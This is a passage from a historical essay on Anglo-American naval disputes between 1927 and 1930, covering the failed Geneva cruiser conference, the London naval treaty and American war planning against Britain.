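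Prestige explains this better. A country preparing to force its convoys through a blockade would need to build the cruisers a treaty allowed it. Yet in November 1928 Craigie himself advised that the Americans would probably not build up to their treaty limits, and that equality on paper would weaken the campaign for a fleet "second to none". By then he was recommending that Britain start with a naval agreement and turn to belligerent rights afterwards.

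Trade rivalry is hard to separate from the blockade question, because a country with few exports has little to fear from British searches. But the rivalry does not explain much on its own. As Secretary of Commerce, Hoover had campaigned against British control of the rubber supply, and a Foreign Office memorandum predicted that he would push commercial and maritime competition "to the utmost". As President, he still wanted American business to expand abroad, but he made ending naval competition one of his first foreign policy aims.

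The outcome in 1930 also counts against Chamberlain's diagnosis, because the two governments agreed on cruisers in London without settling anything about neutral trade. They could postpone that subject because no war requiring a British blockade was in sight, so their success does not prove that the dispute was harmless. But it suggests that most Americans who wanted equality wanted it for its own sake. The memory of 1915 gave them a practical reason to demand it in cruisers as well as battleships, and made British talk of special needs sound like a plan to stop American ships again.

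### American neutrality law after 1935

Congress then gave up much of the neutral trade that the dispute was about. By the mid-1930s many Americans believed that their insistence on trading and travelling in a war zone had drawn them into the First World War. The Neutrality Act of August 1935 banned arms exports to countries at war and forbade American ships to carry arms to them. Congress added a ban on loans to countries at war in 1936. In 1937 it let the President require these countries to pay for other American goods before the goods left port and to carry them in foreign ships, a system known as "cash and carry".

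The Neutrality Act of November 1939 lifted the arms embargo, put all goods on a cash-and-carry basis, and kept American ships out of combat zones defined by the President. Warring countries now had to pay for goods up front and collect them in foreign ships. This favoured Britain, which had the ships to collect its purchases and the navy to stop Germany from doing the same, although it had to find the dollars. Roosevelt's first combat zone covered the North Sea and the Channel. American ships could no longer legally carry wheat and cotton from New York to Rotterdam, so British patrols would have no occasion to stop them on that route. The State Department still protested that winter about searches of the mail and delays to ships at Gibraltar, but neither government treated these disputes as a reason to compare the sizes of their cruiser fleets.

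## Why could Britain and America not agree on cruisers at Geneva in 1927?

The Washington treaty had set no limit on how many cruisers a country could own. Britain, the United States and Japan met at Geneva on 20 June 1927 to negotiate one, but the conference ended on 4 August without a treaty. By then the British delegates had said publicly that they accepted parity with the United States, but the two countries could not agree on how to measure it.

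President Calvin Coolidge called the conference largely because of a dispute with Congress over building cruisers. As Christopher Hall explains, Britain had eleven 10,000-ton cruisers under construction in 1926 and the United States had two. Coolidge left the money for three more out of his budget, but Congress restored it, and supporters of a big navy then tried to authorise another ten. A treaty would have spared him the choice between building more cruisers and falling behind Britain. France declined his invitation, arguing that governments had to limit armies, navies and air forces together, and Italy also declined.

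### Seventy ships or twenty-five

The Admiralty wanted 70 cruisers, 25 for the battle fleet and 45 to protect trade. The fleet figure allowed five cruisers for every three battleships. About twelve of the 45 trade cruisers would be refitting or refuelling at any moment, leaving roughly one for every 2,500 miles of Britain's 80,000 miles of trade routes. Allowing for the shipping that each country had at sea, the Admiralty thought 47 cruisers enough for the United States and 21 for Japan. It called its own 45 trade cruisers an absolute need, meaning that the number did not depend on what other countries built.

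Hall doubts this reasoning. Submarines had done far more than surface raiders to threaten Britain with starvation, and destroyers with depth charges had countered them. A cruiser with 6-inch guns would also have no clear advantage over a raider with the same guns. The Americans had reason to be suspicious too, since Britain was arguing for small cruisers after laying down thirteen of the largest permitted size in five years. Britain's need was also less absolute than the Admiralty maintained. According to the Cabinet minutes that Szudarek cites, ministers heard on 4 July that if America built 70 cruisers, Japan would ask for 50, and the Admiralty would then want more than 70.

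The US Navy had few overseas bases, so it wanted large cruisers that could operate far from home and carry 8-inch guns. Frank Kellogg, the Secretary of State, told the British ambassador that without bases, cruisers limited to 6-inch guns would do comparatively little to protect American merchant ships in wartime. The Americans also worried about British liners, which could carry 6-inch guns and so match a light cruiser.

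### One ceiling, two fleets

Equal tonnage had worked for battleships because both navies wanted much the same ship, so fifteen battleships of 35,000 tons were a fair match for fifteen others. But the two navies wanted different kinds of cruiser, and the same tonnage would produce two very different fleets.

On 5 July Admiral Hilary Jones, the American naval delegate, offered a limit of 400,000 tons of cruisers for each country until the end of 1936. Within that limit, the United States would be free to build 25 cruisers of 10,000 tons. The table shows how many cruisers the tonnage would allow if every smaller cruiser weighed 6,000 tons, the maximum Britain favoured by mid-July.

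| How a navy spends 400,000 tons | Large cruisers | Small cruisers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, on Jones's plan | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Britain, copying the Americans | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Britain, with 12 large cruisers | 12 | 46 | 58 |
| Britain, with no large cruisers | 0 | 66 | 66 |

Britain could not reach 70 cruisers in any of these ways. It would have needed 468,000 tons for 12 large cruisers and 58 small ones. The Admiralty assumed that the small cruisers would be 8,000 tons each, and calculated that 400,000 tons would give Britain only 47 ships.

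If Britain had chosen 12 large cruisers and 46 small ones, it would have had eight more ships than the United States but fewer than half as many large ones. British 10,000-ton cruisers carried eight 8-inch guns each. If the American ones had carried the same number, the United States would have had 200 such guns to Britain's 96. Jones also wanted the right to put 8-inch guns on the smaller ships. Britain's cruisers would also have been more scattered. In The Spectator's (1927) summary, Winston Churchill, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, reportedly argued to the Cabinet that Britain would use most of its tonnage on small, unthreatening vessels for policing the Empire, while America would use most of its own on ships with real fighting strength.

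The Americans had equally good reasons to object to the British figures. Britain first asked for about 600,000 tons. The United States could have claimed the same amount, but it had only about 335,000 tons of cruisers built and under construction, some of them very old. Congress was unlikely to pay for the rest, so the United States would probably not have built up to the parity the treaty allowed. Kellogg said that accepting such figures would make the administration a "laughing stock", since it had called the conference to limit navies.

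Britain also suggested limiting the 10,000-ton cruisers but not the smaller ones. That would have capped the type the Americans wanted while letting Britain build as many of the smaller cruisers it preferred as it liked. American officials replied that parity could be measured only by equal tonnage in each class, as the Evening Post's *Americans Amazed* (1927) reported.

### Proposals and compromises

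The two governments had not compared their plans beforehand. The Admiralty intended to surprise the Americans, and the State Department thought preliminary talks unnecessary. William Bridgeman, the First Lord of the Admiralty, led the British delegation with Lord Robert Cecil. Hugh Gibson, the ambassador to Belgium, led the American one. At the opening, the Americans proposed applying the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927), in U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings, described the proposed tonnages as not far below existing strength. To save money, Bridgeman proposed smaller battleships that would serve for 26 years instead of 20. The Americans were unwilling to reopen the battleship terms without France and Italy.

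| Date | Proposed by | Limit for Britain and for the United States | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June | United States | 250,000–300,000 tons of cruisers | Japan to have three-fifths |
| 28 June | Britain | none agreed; Britain claims 70 cruisers, about 600,000 tons | 15 of the British cruisers to be large |
| 5 July | United States | 400,000 tons of cruisers | up to 25 large American cruisers |
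| 12 July | junior delegates of all three | 550,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers | 12 large cruisers each, 8 for Japan; 6-inch guns on other new cruisers |
| 17 July | Britain and Japan | 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers | as on 12 July, with 325,000 tons for Japan and a quarter extra in old ships |
| 28 July | Britain | 590,000 tons of cruisers, destroyers and submarines | as on 12 July, with 385,000 tons for Japan |
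| 2 August | Japan | Britain and Japan build only what they have already approved, until the end of 1931 | United States not to exceed Britain; 12 large cruisers each, 8 for Japan |

Japan wanted low totals and a better ratio than the three-fifths it had accepted at Washington. Its delegates stayed carefully neutral, which annoyed the British. Hall finds their neutrality understandable because Japan feared that Britain and America might combine against it, though he thinks such a combination was unlikely. The Japanese also did more than anyone else to find a compromise. One of their ideas was to let Britain keep old small cruisers outside the total, which would give it more ships without entitling the Americans to more new tonnage.

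For a few days in July this seemed likely to succeed. According to Time, Gibson told reporters that the Americans could be happy with either the British or the Japanese figure if the other were dropped. On 14 July he told the full conference that if Britain and Japan could agree, he felt sure the Americans could complete the agreement. Three days later Britain and Japan had a joint scheme. A Foreign Office official with the delegation wrote that it seemed to give Britain everything it wanted. But the Cabinet called Bridgeman and Cecil back to London.

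### The split in the Cabinet

At the end of June, Bridgeman told Gibson and the Associated Press that Britain did not dispute America's right to match it in any type of warship. The Foreign Office told its ambassador in Washington to confirm this, but cancelled the instruction half an hour later after the Admiralty objected. On 4 July, Admiral David Beatty, the professional head of the navy, told ministers that Britain had previously accepted parity only in the battle fleet. The ministers decided they had to support Bridgeman and sent the ambassador a new instruction. The government had now conceded the principle of parity in all types of warship, although many of its members rejected it.

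Churchill was the most determined of them. In a memorandum of 29 June he argued that real parity was impossible between a country whose navy was its life and one whose navy was for prestige: "Parity for the former is supremacy for the latter." On 20 July he wrote of the Americans, "They risk nothing, we risk everything." The blog post *anglo american war of 1928* (2012) quotes him as writing in 1927 that it was right, in the interests of peace, to keep calling war with the United States "unthinkable", but that "everyone knows that this is not true".

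Churchill had identified a weakness in the government's public position. If war was unthinkable, Britain had no reason to care how many cruisers America built. Lord Grey, the former Foreign Secretary, drew that conclusion in July. The Spectator's *Geneva* (1927) reported his advice that Britain should ignore the United States in its building plans if agreement proved difficult. In October, Lloyd George asked why the government did not act as though war were unthinkable. Churchill was not predicting war, however. He was trying to cut the navy's budget at the time and did not believe Britain needed 70 cruisers. Leo Amery, the Dominions Secretary, could not see how this fitted with Churchill's demand for supremacy. He understood Churchill to mean that if Britain firmly refused parity, the Americans would accept the refusal, and Britain could then build very little.

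Lord Birkenhead, the Secretary of State for India, warned that real parity in light cruisers would make Britain "the vassals of the United States" in any future quarrel, and threatened to resign. Amery preferred to concede parity and hope that the Americans would not build or the Senate would reject the treaty. Cecil wanted an agreement even if it left Britain somewhat weaker. He argued that the Americans could build as many ships as they liked in any case, so it was foolish to dispute their right to do so.

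In the Cabinet vote on 26 July, ten ministers backed a treaty lasting until 1936 that would restrict the smaller cruisers to 6-inch guns. Six, including Bridgeman, Cecil, Balfour and the Foreign Secretary, Austen Chamberlain, were willing to let the delegates accept 8-inch guns in a temporary agreement until 1931 if they could get nothing else. The majority knew that its terms might end the conference. The next day the government told Parliament that it could accept a temporary arrangement on cruisers, but not as "an immutable principle". To the Americans, Britain seemed to be taking back Bridgeman's promise.

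### The breakdown

When the delegates returned to Geneva, Gibson told them that he had no authority to sign a treaty that barred 8-inch guns from new cruisers. Allen Dulles, the American legal adviser, suggested an escape clause under which a country that felt threatened by another's building could recall the conference and, if that failed, leave the treaty at a year's notice. Admiral Charles Madden, Beatty's successor, objected even to a British version of this clause, because the Americans might later start a programme of 8,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns and make the 6-inch ships Britain had built in the meantime obsolete.

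The Cabinet discussed the clause on 3 August. Churchill, Birkenhead and the Home Secretary, William Joynson-Hicks, threatened to resign if Britain gave way on the 6-inch gun, and Cecil threatened to resign if it did not. Ministers rejected the clause but were willing to consider an amended version of Japan's last proposal. That evening the Americans refused to discuss the proposal unless Britain also accepted a limit of 400,000 tons.

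The conference closed the next day. In a joint statement, which the Press Association's *Geneva Conference Fails* summarised, the three governments declared their friendship and promised to keep studying the cruiser problem. McKercher's *The Onset of Naval Deadlock, June–August 1927* (1984) notes that they had agreed on classes and maximum sizes for destroyers and submarines, and had decided not to limit minesweepers and similar craft. Bridgeman offered to sign what they had agreed, but the Americans would not sign anything that left out total cruiser tonnage.

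Cecil resigned on 9 August and explained why in a speech to the House of Lords in November. It is hard to say whether the concession he wanted would have produced a treaty. Szudarek thinks not, because the two sides were still too far apart on tonnage, and the American demand of 3 August supports this view. Hall thinks Cecil's approach offered perhaps the only chance of a treaty. A few days earlier, Gibson had said he saw no insuperable difficulties apart from the cruiser question. The Americans were therefore inflexible on guns, but they may have had some room to move on total tonnage.

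### Beatty, Shearer and the blame

Lisio (2014), in *War at the Peace Table*, gives the harshest account of the British side. Lisio argues that Beatty lured the Americans, the Japanese and his own Cabinet into the conference to get a treaty that would reduce the effect of secret weaknesses in British cruisers and preserve British supremacy. According to Lisio, Beatty promised Coolidge, through Jones, equality in every class, but never meant to keep the promise. Lisio adds that Coolidge confidentially offered a compromise based on "combat equivalency", which would have allowed Britain more of the small cruisers it wanted, and that Beatty quietly rejected it.

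There is good evidence that Beatty misled the Americans. Jones visited London in 1926 and reported that Beatty had "unequivocally agreed" to extend the Washington ratios to all classes of ship, except that he wanted Japan to have less than three-fifths of Britain's cruisers. A British diplomatic record of the Admiralty's talks with Jones includes a reservation about the number of cruisers Britain would need. But if Beatty made the reservation clearly, Jones did not understand it. The Admiralty then kept its figures secret until the conference had begun.

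The claim that Beatty deceived the Cabinet is harder to accept in full. On 20 May 1927 the Committee of Imperial Defence examined the Admiralty's plan, which contained the figures of 70, 47 and 21. Chamberlain pointed out that the Americans would certainly demand parity. Beatty said openly that he did not want to limit small cruisers, and the Cabinet approved the plan five days later. Ministers therefore knew the terms and could see that a quarrel was likely. The Admiralty technical reports that Lisio relies on may well show that Beatty hid his reasons from ministers, who heard mostly about saving £5 million a year. The word "lured" also overstates Beatty's part in bringing about the conference. The Admiralty had been preparing to propose its own conference in London, and Coolidge had strong domestic reasons to call his first.

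Other historians spread the blame more widely. McKercher, whom Szudarek quotes, blames all three countries but gives "the lion's share" to the United States. Hall blames the lack of preparation, the dominance of admirals on both sides, and leaders who were on holiday at critical moments. The Americans also communicated badly. In mid-July Kellogg said he had never heard of Jones's claim to 25 large cruisers. Hall takes this to mean that Gibson had not reported it, but Szudarek found that Gibson had sent it to Washington on 5 July, so Kellogg had either missed it or was not being candid. If Coolidge really offered Britain more small cruisers, Beatty's part in the failure was larger than these accounts allow. But concealment does not explain why equal tonnage failed. If Beatty had shown Jones all his figures in 1926, the two navies would still have wanted different fleets, and they would probably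 have had the same quarrel some months earlier.

William Shearer, a lobbyist for American shipbuilders, was also in Geneva, encouraging hostile press coverage. Because the delegates met behind closed doors, reporters depended on rumour and on people like him. Bridgeman complained of "gross misrepresentation", and Hall says the American press almost unanimously opposed limitation. But Hall thinks it impossible to assess how much the newspapers contributed to the breakdown. Both navies had fixed their demands in April, two months before the conference opened. Shearer may have made it harder for either government to back down, but no one has shown that he changed a delegation's position. In 1929 a Senate investigation of Shearer embarrassed the opponents of naval limitation and so helped the next conference.

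Churchill's influence is easier to trace. He argued against parity from the first Cabinet discussion and led the ministers who would rather let the conference fail than concede on guns. He had expected the Americans to do little in response, and in November he persuaded the government to lay down only one of the three cruisers planned for that year. On 14 December the chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee presented a $740 million programme to build 71 warships. It included 25 cruisers of 10,000 tons each, the number Jones had asked for at Geneva.

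## How did the crisis of 1928–29 end in the London treaty of 1930?

Relations between Britain and the United States kept getting worse for eighteen months after the Geneva conference failed. In February 1929 Congress voted for fifteen large cruisers. Fourteen months later the two countries signed the London treaty, which extended parity to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. During those fourteen months, both countries changed leaders and Britain cut its demand from 70 cruisers to 50.

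### A bargain with France

In 1928 the British government tried to make progress on cruisers by negotiating with France. Disagreement between the two countries had deadlocked the League of Nations commission preparing a general disarmament conference. Britain wanted separate limits for each class of warship, which France opposed, and France wanted no limit on the number of conscripts it trained. Christopher Hall describes how Austen Chamberlain hinted to his French counterpart, Aristide Briand, that Britain might give way on armies if France gave way on ships.

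In June a French naval officer, Captain Deluze, suggested limiting only surface ships with guns larger than 6 inches. Chamberlain accepted, not knowing that Deluze had spoken without authority. Deluze nearly lost his post for it. The French admirals then saw the advantages of a deal, and Britain and France reached one by the end of July. It would limit only cruisers with 8-inch guns and submarines of more than 600 tons, and would allow all five naval powers equal tonnages of each. Britain would stop asking for limits on trained army reserves.

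The Americans saw this as the British idea they had rejected at Geneva, which capped large cruisers but not small ones. Chamberlain also handled the news badly. He announced the agreement in the Commons on 30 July but kept the terms secret, and many Americans suspected a naval alliance. His note to Washington left out the concession on army reserves, the only part the Americans did not mind. On 21 September William Randolph Hearst's *New York American* published a leaked French circular that explained the terms. The American government rejected the plan that month.

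President Coolidge was still angry about Geneva. On Armistice Day 1928 he accused foreign governments of using disarmament "to advance their own self-interest" and urged the Senate to pass the cruiser bill. Two days later Lloyd George told the Commons that antagonising America was "sheer madness".

The bill before the Senate was a reduced version of the 71-ship programme of December 1927. Churches and peace societies had campaigned against the original, and the House had cut it to fifteen cruisers and an aircraft carrier, costing $275 million. The Senate passed the reduced bill by 68 votes to 12 on 5 February 1929, and Coolidge signed it later that month.

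John Wheeler-Bennett, a British writer on international affairs, probably overstated British hostility to America in these months when he thought it comparable only to that towards Germany before 1914. Britain had not answered the American programme with a larger one of its own. On 28 January, a week before the Senate vote, Chamberlain had publicly suggested naval equality with the United States, "an admission we have never made to any other nation".

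### The formula in the President's safe

Before Herbert Hoover became President in March 1929, he discussed sending Edward Price Bell, a Chicago newspaperman, to London to find out whether Stanley Baldwin would meet with Hoover. Bell had no official position, so Hoover could disown the mission if it caused embarrassment.

On 22 April Hugh Gibson, who had led the American delegation in 1927, told the League's commission that his government would consider a "yardstick" for comparing warships by age, displacement and gun size instead of by tonnage alone. When Robert Craigie of the Foreign Office pressed him for details, Gibson said the formula was "ready in the President's safe". Time reported that he was keeping the "Hoover Formula" in his pocket.

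No such formula existed. The Secretary of the Navy first asked for one on 31 May, in a letter to the General Board, his advisory council of senior officers. Late in June Gibson had to tell Craigie that the President had sent the yardstick back to the Navy Department "for certain repairs and modifications". Charles Evans Hughes had already asked the Board for a "yardstick" in 1921, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, a lecture on the Board's part in naval limitation.

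An example with invented discounts shows the attraction of a yardstick. A new cruiser with 8-inch guns counts at its full tonnage. The yardstick deducts 2.5 per cent of any cruiser's tonnage for each year of age, then a fifth of the remainder if the cruiser has 6-inch guns.

| Cruiser (illustrative) | Actual tons | After discount for age | After discount for guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 8-inch guns | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
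| New, 6-inch guns | 7,500 | 7,500 | 6,000 |
| Ten years old, 6-inch guns | 5,000 | 3,750 | 3,000 |

Three of the large cruisers, weighing 30,000 tons, count as 30,000 yardstick tons. So do seven small cruisers, three new and four old, that weigh 42,500 tons. If one navy has the three large ships and the other has the seven small ones, both governments can tell their voters that the fleets are equal.

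The hard part is choosing the discounts. If a ship with 6-inch guns loses only a tenth of its value instead of a fifth, the seven ships come to 33,750 yardstick tons, and their owner must scrap one of the new cruisers or two of the old ones. Each navy knew which ships it had and which it wanted, so it could work out which formula would suit it before agreeing to any, and the navies would repeat their old argument about cruisers in more technical terms.

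In a speech of June 1929, Charles Dawes, a former Vice-President whom Hoover had sent to London as ambassador, said that naval experts could certainly define the fighting strength of a ship. But if experts from several countries met to settle a final definition, he would "expect a failure to agree" (Papers Past, *Dawes' Naval "Yardstick"*). He wanted each government to consult its own experts separately and leave the bargaining to statesmen.

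The American experts would not produce a formula even for their own side. The General Board doubted that any calculation could measure a ship's value in combat, and advised using only age and displacement if the government insisted on a formula. In July Henry Stimson, the Secretary of State, drew up his own, which treated 8,100 tons of large cruiser as equal to 9,000 tons of small cruiser or 10,000 tons of destroyer. The Board rejected it, arguing that destroyers did a different job and that recognising two kinds of cruiser might oblige the navy to operate the smaller kind.

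In August a New York newspaper report, reprinted in Papers Past's *Reduction of Sea Power*, predicted that the yardstick would give a low value to cruisers used mainly for policing the seas, which would have suited Britain very well. MacDonald repeatedly asked to see the formula but never saw it. Gibson had already suggested on 27 June that the two governments could each state the smallest fleet they would accept and call the result parity, and that somebody could make the yardstick fit afterwards.

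### From seventy cruisers to fifty

The Conservatives lost the general election of 30 May, and Ramsay MacDonald formed a minority Labour government. Dawes landed in England on 14 June and met MacDonald in Scotland two days later. They agreed to postpone the question of belligerent rights until they had reached agreement on warships.

On 8 July MacDonald wrote out a basis for talks, which Dawes (1929) telegraphed to Washington. It proposed that the Kellogg–Briand Pact be the starting point for disarmament, that the two countries reduce their navies rather than just limit them, and that parity between them be assumed. The State Department (1929) accepted these points three days later. By late July a State Department summary recorded agreement on "parity in combatant strength", applied separately to each class of warship. MacDonald had conceded by letter the principle that nearly broke up Baldwin's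 Cabinet in 1927. He also halted work on two cruisers, and Hoover delayed three.

The level of parity was harder to agree on. Stimson pointed out on 22 July that Britain had 402,800 tons of cruisers built, under construction or authorised, against about 300,000 for the United States, and that no yardstick was likely to bridge the gap. Senator Borah said in a statement printed in Papers Past's *Naval Limitations* that parity with reduction meant a great deal to him, but parity "coupled merely with limitations means very little".

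MacDonald first proposed 60 British cruisers, 15 heavy and 45 light. Stimson replied that Britain had only 52 in service, so the proposal was an increase. MacDonald answered that a reduction should be measured against what Britain would otherwise have to build. He also reminded Dawes that most of America's cruiser strength was "in a programme" while Britain's was "on the water", so almost any level of parity would require the Americans to build more cruisers.

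On 8 August 1929, MacDonald lowered Britain's demand to 50 cruisers, 15 heavy and 35 light. Britain would have 49 cruisers left in 1936 if it didn't replace any of its aging ships, and he offered to stop at about that number. He had not recalculated how many British trade needed. A week later, Stimson wrote that the two governments were closer to real agreement than they had ever been.

The negotiations nearly broke down at the end of the month, when MacDonald asked to build fourteen new cruisers by 1936. The Americans had understood him to mean seven. Britain would still have 50 cruisers, but more of them would be modern, and their total tonnage would rise to 339,000. Stimson threatened to reconsider everything, then accepted the request.

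Hoover now needed an American figure to set against the British one. Time's *The Presidency* (1929) described him surrounded for hours by admirals, secretaries and experts. According to Hall, the General Board's list matched the British 339,000 tons exactly, with 21 heavy cruisers, the ten existing *Omaha*-class light cruisers and eight new light cruisers. On 11 September Hoover called the Board to the White House, the only time he did so as President, and angrily told the admirals to apply a yardstick. They conceded that an allowance for age might reduce the eight new light cruisers to five, and that an allowance for guns might remove one more, but protested that they did not accept the method. They settled on five, for an American total of 315,000 tons, and this cut of three light cruisers was the yardstick's main practical effect.

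The two governments still differed by only three heavy cruisers. The General Board wanted 21, and MacDonald wanted the United States to stop at 18. He was worried about Japan, which was asking for 70 per cent of the American total. If the United States had 21, Japan would have nearly 15, which was all that Britain planned to have.

MacDonald sailed for America on 28 September. He and Hoover spent the weekend of 5 October at the President's camp on the Rapidan River in Virginia, where Hoover hinted that he might accept 18 heavy cruisers and 17 light ones, but asked MacDonald to keep the figures secret until the conference. Their public statement announced no agreement on ships, but MacDonald's speeches, including one to the Senate, were a great success. Hoover had helped beforehand by ordering an investigation of William Shearer, the shipbuilders' lobbyist at Geneva, telling Stimson that the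 case might be a "useful public example".

### The London conference

The five naval powers met in London on 21 January 1930. Italy demanded parity with France, and France refused, so only Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

Admirals on both sides were still unhappy. Admiral Madden, the head of the Royal Navy, repeated that Britain absolutely needed 70 cruisers, but conceded that 50 might do "for a strictly limited period" if steady replacement continued. The General Board in Washington would go down to 18 heavy cruisers only if parity was set at 250,000 tons, far below anything Britain would accept.

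The American delegates got around the Board by turning to other officers. Senator David Reed of Pennsylvania outlined a plan with 18 heavy cruisers, and Admiral William Pratt, the commander of the US Fleet, backed it. Captain Van Keuren, a ship designer, told the delegates that the 8-inch cruiser was "an artificial type", because its builders had sacrificed armour to fit heavy guns and high speed into 10,000 tons. Two or more 6-inch cruisers could close in on one and beat it by firing faster. Admiral Hilary Jones objected that the plan gave the navy fewer of the ships it most needed and would cost more. Hoover approved the plan anyway on 5 February, and Jones fell ill and went home.

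Reed then worked out a compromise with Matsudaira Tsuneo, the Japanese ambassador in London. Japan accepted 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers and got 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, with equality in submarines. In return the United States would delay its last three heavy cruisers. The Japanese navy opposed the terms in Tokyo before the government accepted them.

The powers signed the treaty on 22 April. The limits below applied to completed ships at the end of 1936 and come from the treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The third row is the sum of the two above it.

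| | United States | Britain and the Dominions | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 tons, at most 18 ships | 146,800 tons, at most 15 ships | 108,400 tons, at most 12 ships |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
| All cruisers | 323,500 tons | 339,000 tons | 208,850 tons |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons |

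Parity was exact in destroyers and submarines. In cruisers, the United States had three more heavy ships and Britain had 15,500 more tons overall. The treaty also let the Americans match Britain's mix of heavy and light cruisers by building 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of their last three heavy ones. If they did so for all three, they would have 15 heavy cruisers and 338,998 tons of cruisers overall, two tons less than Britain. The treaty gave Britain no equivalent option to match the American fleet.

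This option contained the only exchange rate between cruisers that the two governments ever put in a treaty, which valued 10,000 tons of heavy cruiser at 15,166 tons of light cruiser. The rate followed from the sizes of the two fleets, as Gibson had suggested it should, and required no theory of combat. An American fleet with 15 heavy cruisers would have been 45,500 tons short of the British total, and a third of 45,500 is just over 15,166.

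The treaty also included the delay that Reed had promised Japan. The United States could not finish its sixteenth heavy cruiser before 1936, its seventeenth before 1937 or its eighteenth before 1938, so it could have at most one more heavy cruiser than Britain until the treaty ran out. Britain could complete no more than 91,000 tons of replacement cruisers by the end of 1936, apart from those already under construction.

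France and Italy were still free to build, which worried Britain most because their fleets were in the Mediterranean. To deal with this, Article 21, known as the escalator clause, let any of the three powers raise its own limits if it thought that new construction by an outside country materially affected its security. It first had to tell the other two how much it needed and why, but it did not need their consent. They could then make proportionate increases in the same classes. The ceilings were therefore firm only as long as the French and Italian programmes stayed modest.

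The three powers also agreed to put off all new battleships until after 1936. Britain was to dispose of five old ones, the United States three and Japan one, though each could keep one of these, partly disarmed, for training. This brought the battle fleets down to 15, 15 and 9, the numbers they were due to reach some years later under the Washington treaty.

### Why it worked this time

The Depression came too late to produce the bargain, though it is a popular explanation for the treaty. The blog Naval Gazing (2019) names the collapse of the world economy as one of two major factors in the conference's success. But MacDonald had offered 50 cruisers in August 1929, and Hoover had his figure of 315,000 tons in September. Wall Street crashed at the end of October, after MacDonald had left Washington. Falling revenue may have made it easier to postpone building battleships the following spring.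 But unemployment was also an argument for building them, and MacDonald used it when he told Hoover that a complete halt in battleship construction would cause "dislocation in the yards".

The American threat to build mattered more. In 1927 it was uncertain whether Congress would ever pay for the cruisers the Americans claimed, but a law passed in February 1929 authorised fifteen. Chamberlain's conciliatory speech, made while the Senate was debating the bill, suggests that ministers had noticed the threat. But a larger American programme does not explain why Britain settled for a smaller fleet, since the Admiralty could have used it to argue for more ships. Nor was MacDonald easily frightened. Early in 1929 he told the American socialist Norman Thomas that he would not lift a finger to stop the Americans filling the Atlantic with warships. The threat made a treaty more valuable to Britain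 but did not determine its terms.

Hall puts great weight on the meeting on the Rapidan, which he thinks gave both governments the will to succeed. The dates suggest that much of the visit's effect came before it took place. MacDonald badly wanted to go, and Stimson would not allow the visit to be announced until the General Board had reported. MacDonald's private secretary, Robert Vansittart, was in Washington urging Hoover to hurry. The Board gave way on 11 September, and London announced the visit the next day.

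It is harder to say how much depended on MacDonald himself. Baldwin had also welcomed the idea of meeting Hoover, and in April had told Frank Kellogg, the former Secretary of State, that a yardstick could lead to an agreement. If Baldwin had won the election, he would probably have gone to Washington. But it is difficult to imagine his Cabinet offering 50 cruisers, since Churchill and others had preferred to let the 1927 conference fail.

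Hoover and MacDonald had both decided that civilians should run the negotiations, and this is the most convincing of the usual explanations. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* notes that American governments sometimes followed the Board's advice on arms limitation, sometimes ignored it and sometimes didn't ask for it. In 1929 and 1930 they did all three. But civilians were not always more willing to compromise than naval officers. In July 1927 the British naval team at Geneva accepted the compromise worked out with Japan, while Beatty and ministers in London objected to it. Civilians also needed naval support. In 1930 Reed and Stimson relied on Pratt and Van Keuren to supply a naval case for the plan they wanted. By then the leaders of both governments wanted an agreement enough to choose advisers who would help them get one.

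Andrade concludes in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* that disarmament conferences were more likely to succeed when the antagonisms between the countries were less fundamental. This helps to explain why Britain and America could agree at all, but not why they agreed in London in 1930 and not at Geneva in 1927, when their quarrel was no deeper.

The terms had changed, however. The Americans had wanted a single ceiling at Geneva, but the London treaty set separate ceilings for heavy and light cruisers and let each country have more of the kind it preferred. This was possible only because Britain had lowered its requirement to 50 cruisers, which the United States could match without a building programme too large for Congress. The British Cabinet called 50 cruisers "amply adequate". Madden had agreed to that number only for a limited period, and the treaty was due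 to expire on 31 December 1936.

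## Did Britain and the United States plan for war with each other?

The American armed services planned for war with Britain in detail. In May 1930, a few weeks after the powers signed the London treaty, the Secretary of War and the Secretary of the Navy approved War Plan Red, for a war against the whole British Empire. In 1921 a Canadian officer had written a plan for invading the United States. The British Admiralty worked out how it would fight the Americans but never wrote a formal plan. None of this proves that anyone expected a war, since military staffs also write plans for practice.

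### War Plan Red

American war planners gave each country a colour. The United States was Blue, Britain Red, Canada Crimson and Japan Orange. The Joint Army and Navy Board was responsible for the planning. The two service departments revived the board in July 1919, according to Gleason's *From Associates to Antagonists* (2012), and a planning committee of officers from both services worked under it.

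Britain and the United States were slow to start planning for war with each other. The historian John Major's *War Plan Red* begins the story in August 1920, when the US Army asked its attaché in London to find out whether Britain was planning for war. He replied that Britain could not crush America and so would try to "surround us with potential enemies". Even so, the head of the Army's War Plans Division did not have his staff start on Red, the plan for war with Britain, until December 1925. They took more than four years, although he had reminded them that Napoleon dictated the most successful war plan ever conceived in about two hours.

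The planners expected the war to begin over trade. American exporters would push into markets that Britain had dominated until they threatened British living standards, and Britain would then attack to destroy the American merchant fleet and seize the Panama Canal. The United States would aim to expel Britain from North and South America and eliminate it as a strong trade competitor.

They also rated Britain's strength very highly. They thought the Royal Navy could assemble 14 battleships and four battlecruisers at Halifax, Nova Scotia, within 40 days. That was three more capital ships than the London treaty allowed Britain in total. They expected 148,000 British troops in Canada within 60 days and, with Canadians and contingents from the rest of the Empire, an eventual army of 2.5 million. Gleason cites a lower estimate from the planners' papers, 1.29 million within a year. They expected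 this army to advance from Montreal and Quebec on the factories of the north-eastern states while aircraft bombed Washington, New York and Pittsburgh.

The American answer was to overrun Canada before the British could arrive in strength.

| Target | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Quebec and Montreal | main offensive, to block the St Lawrence route into Canada |
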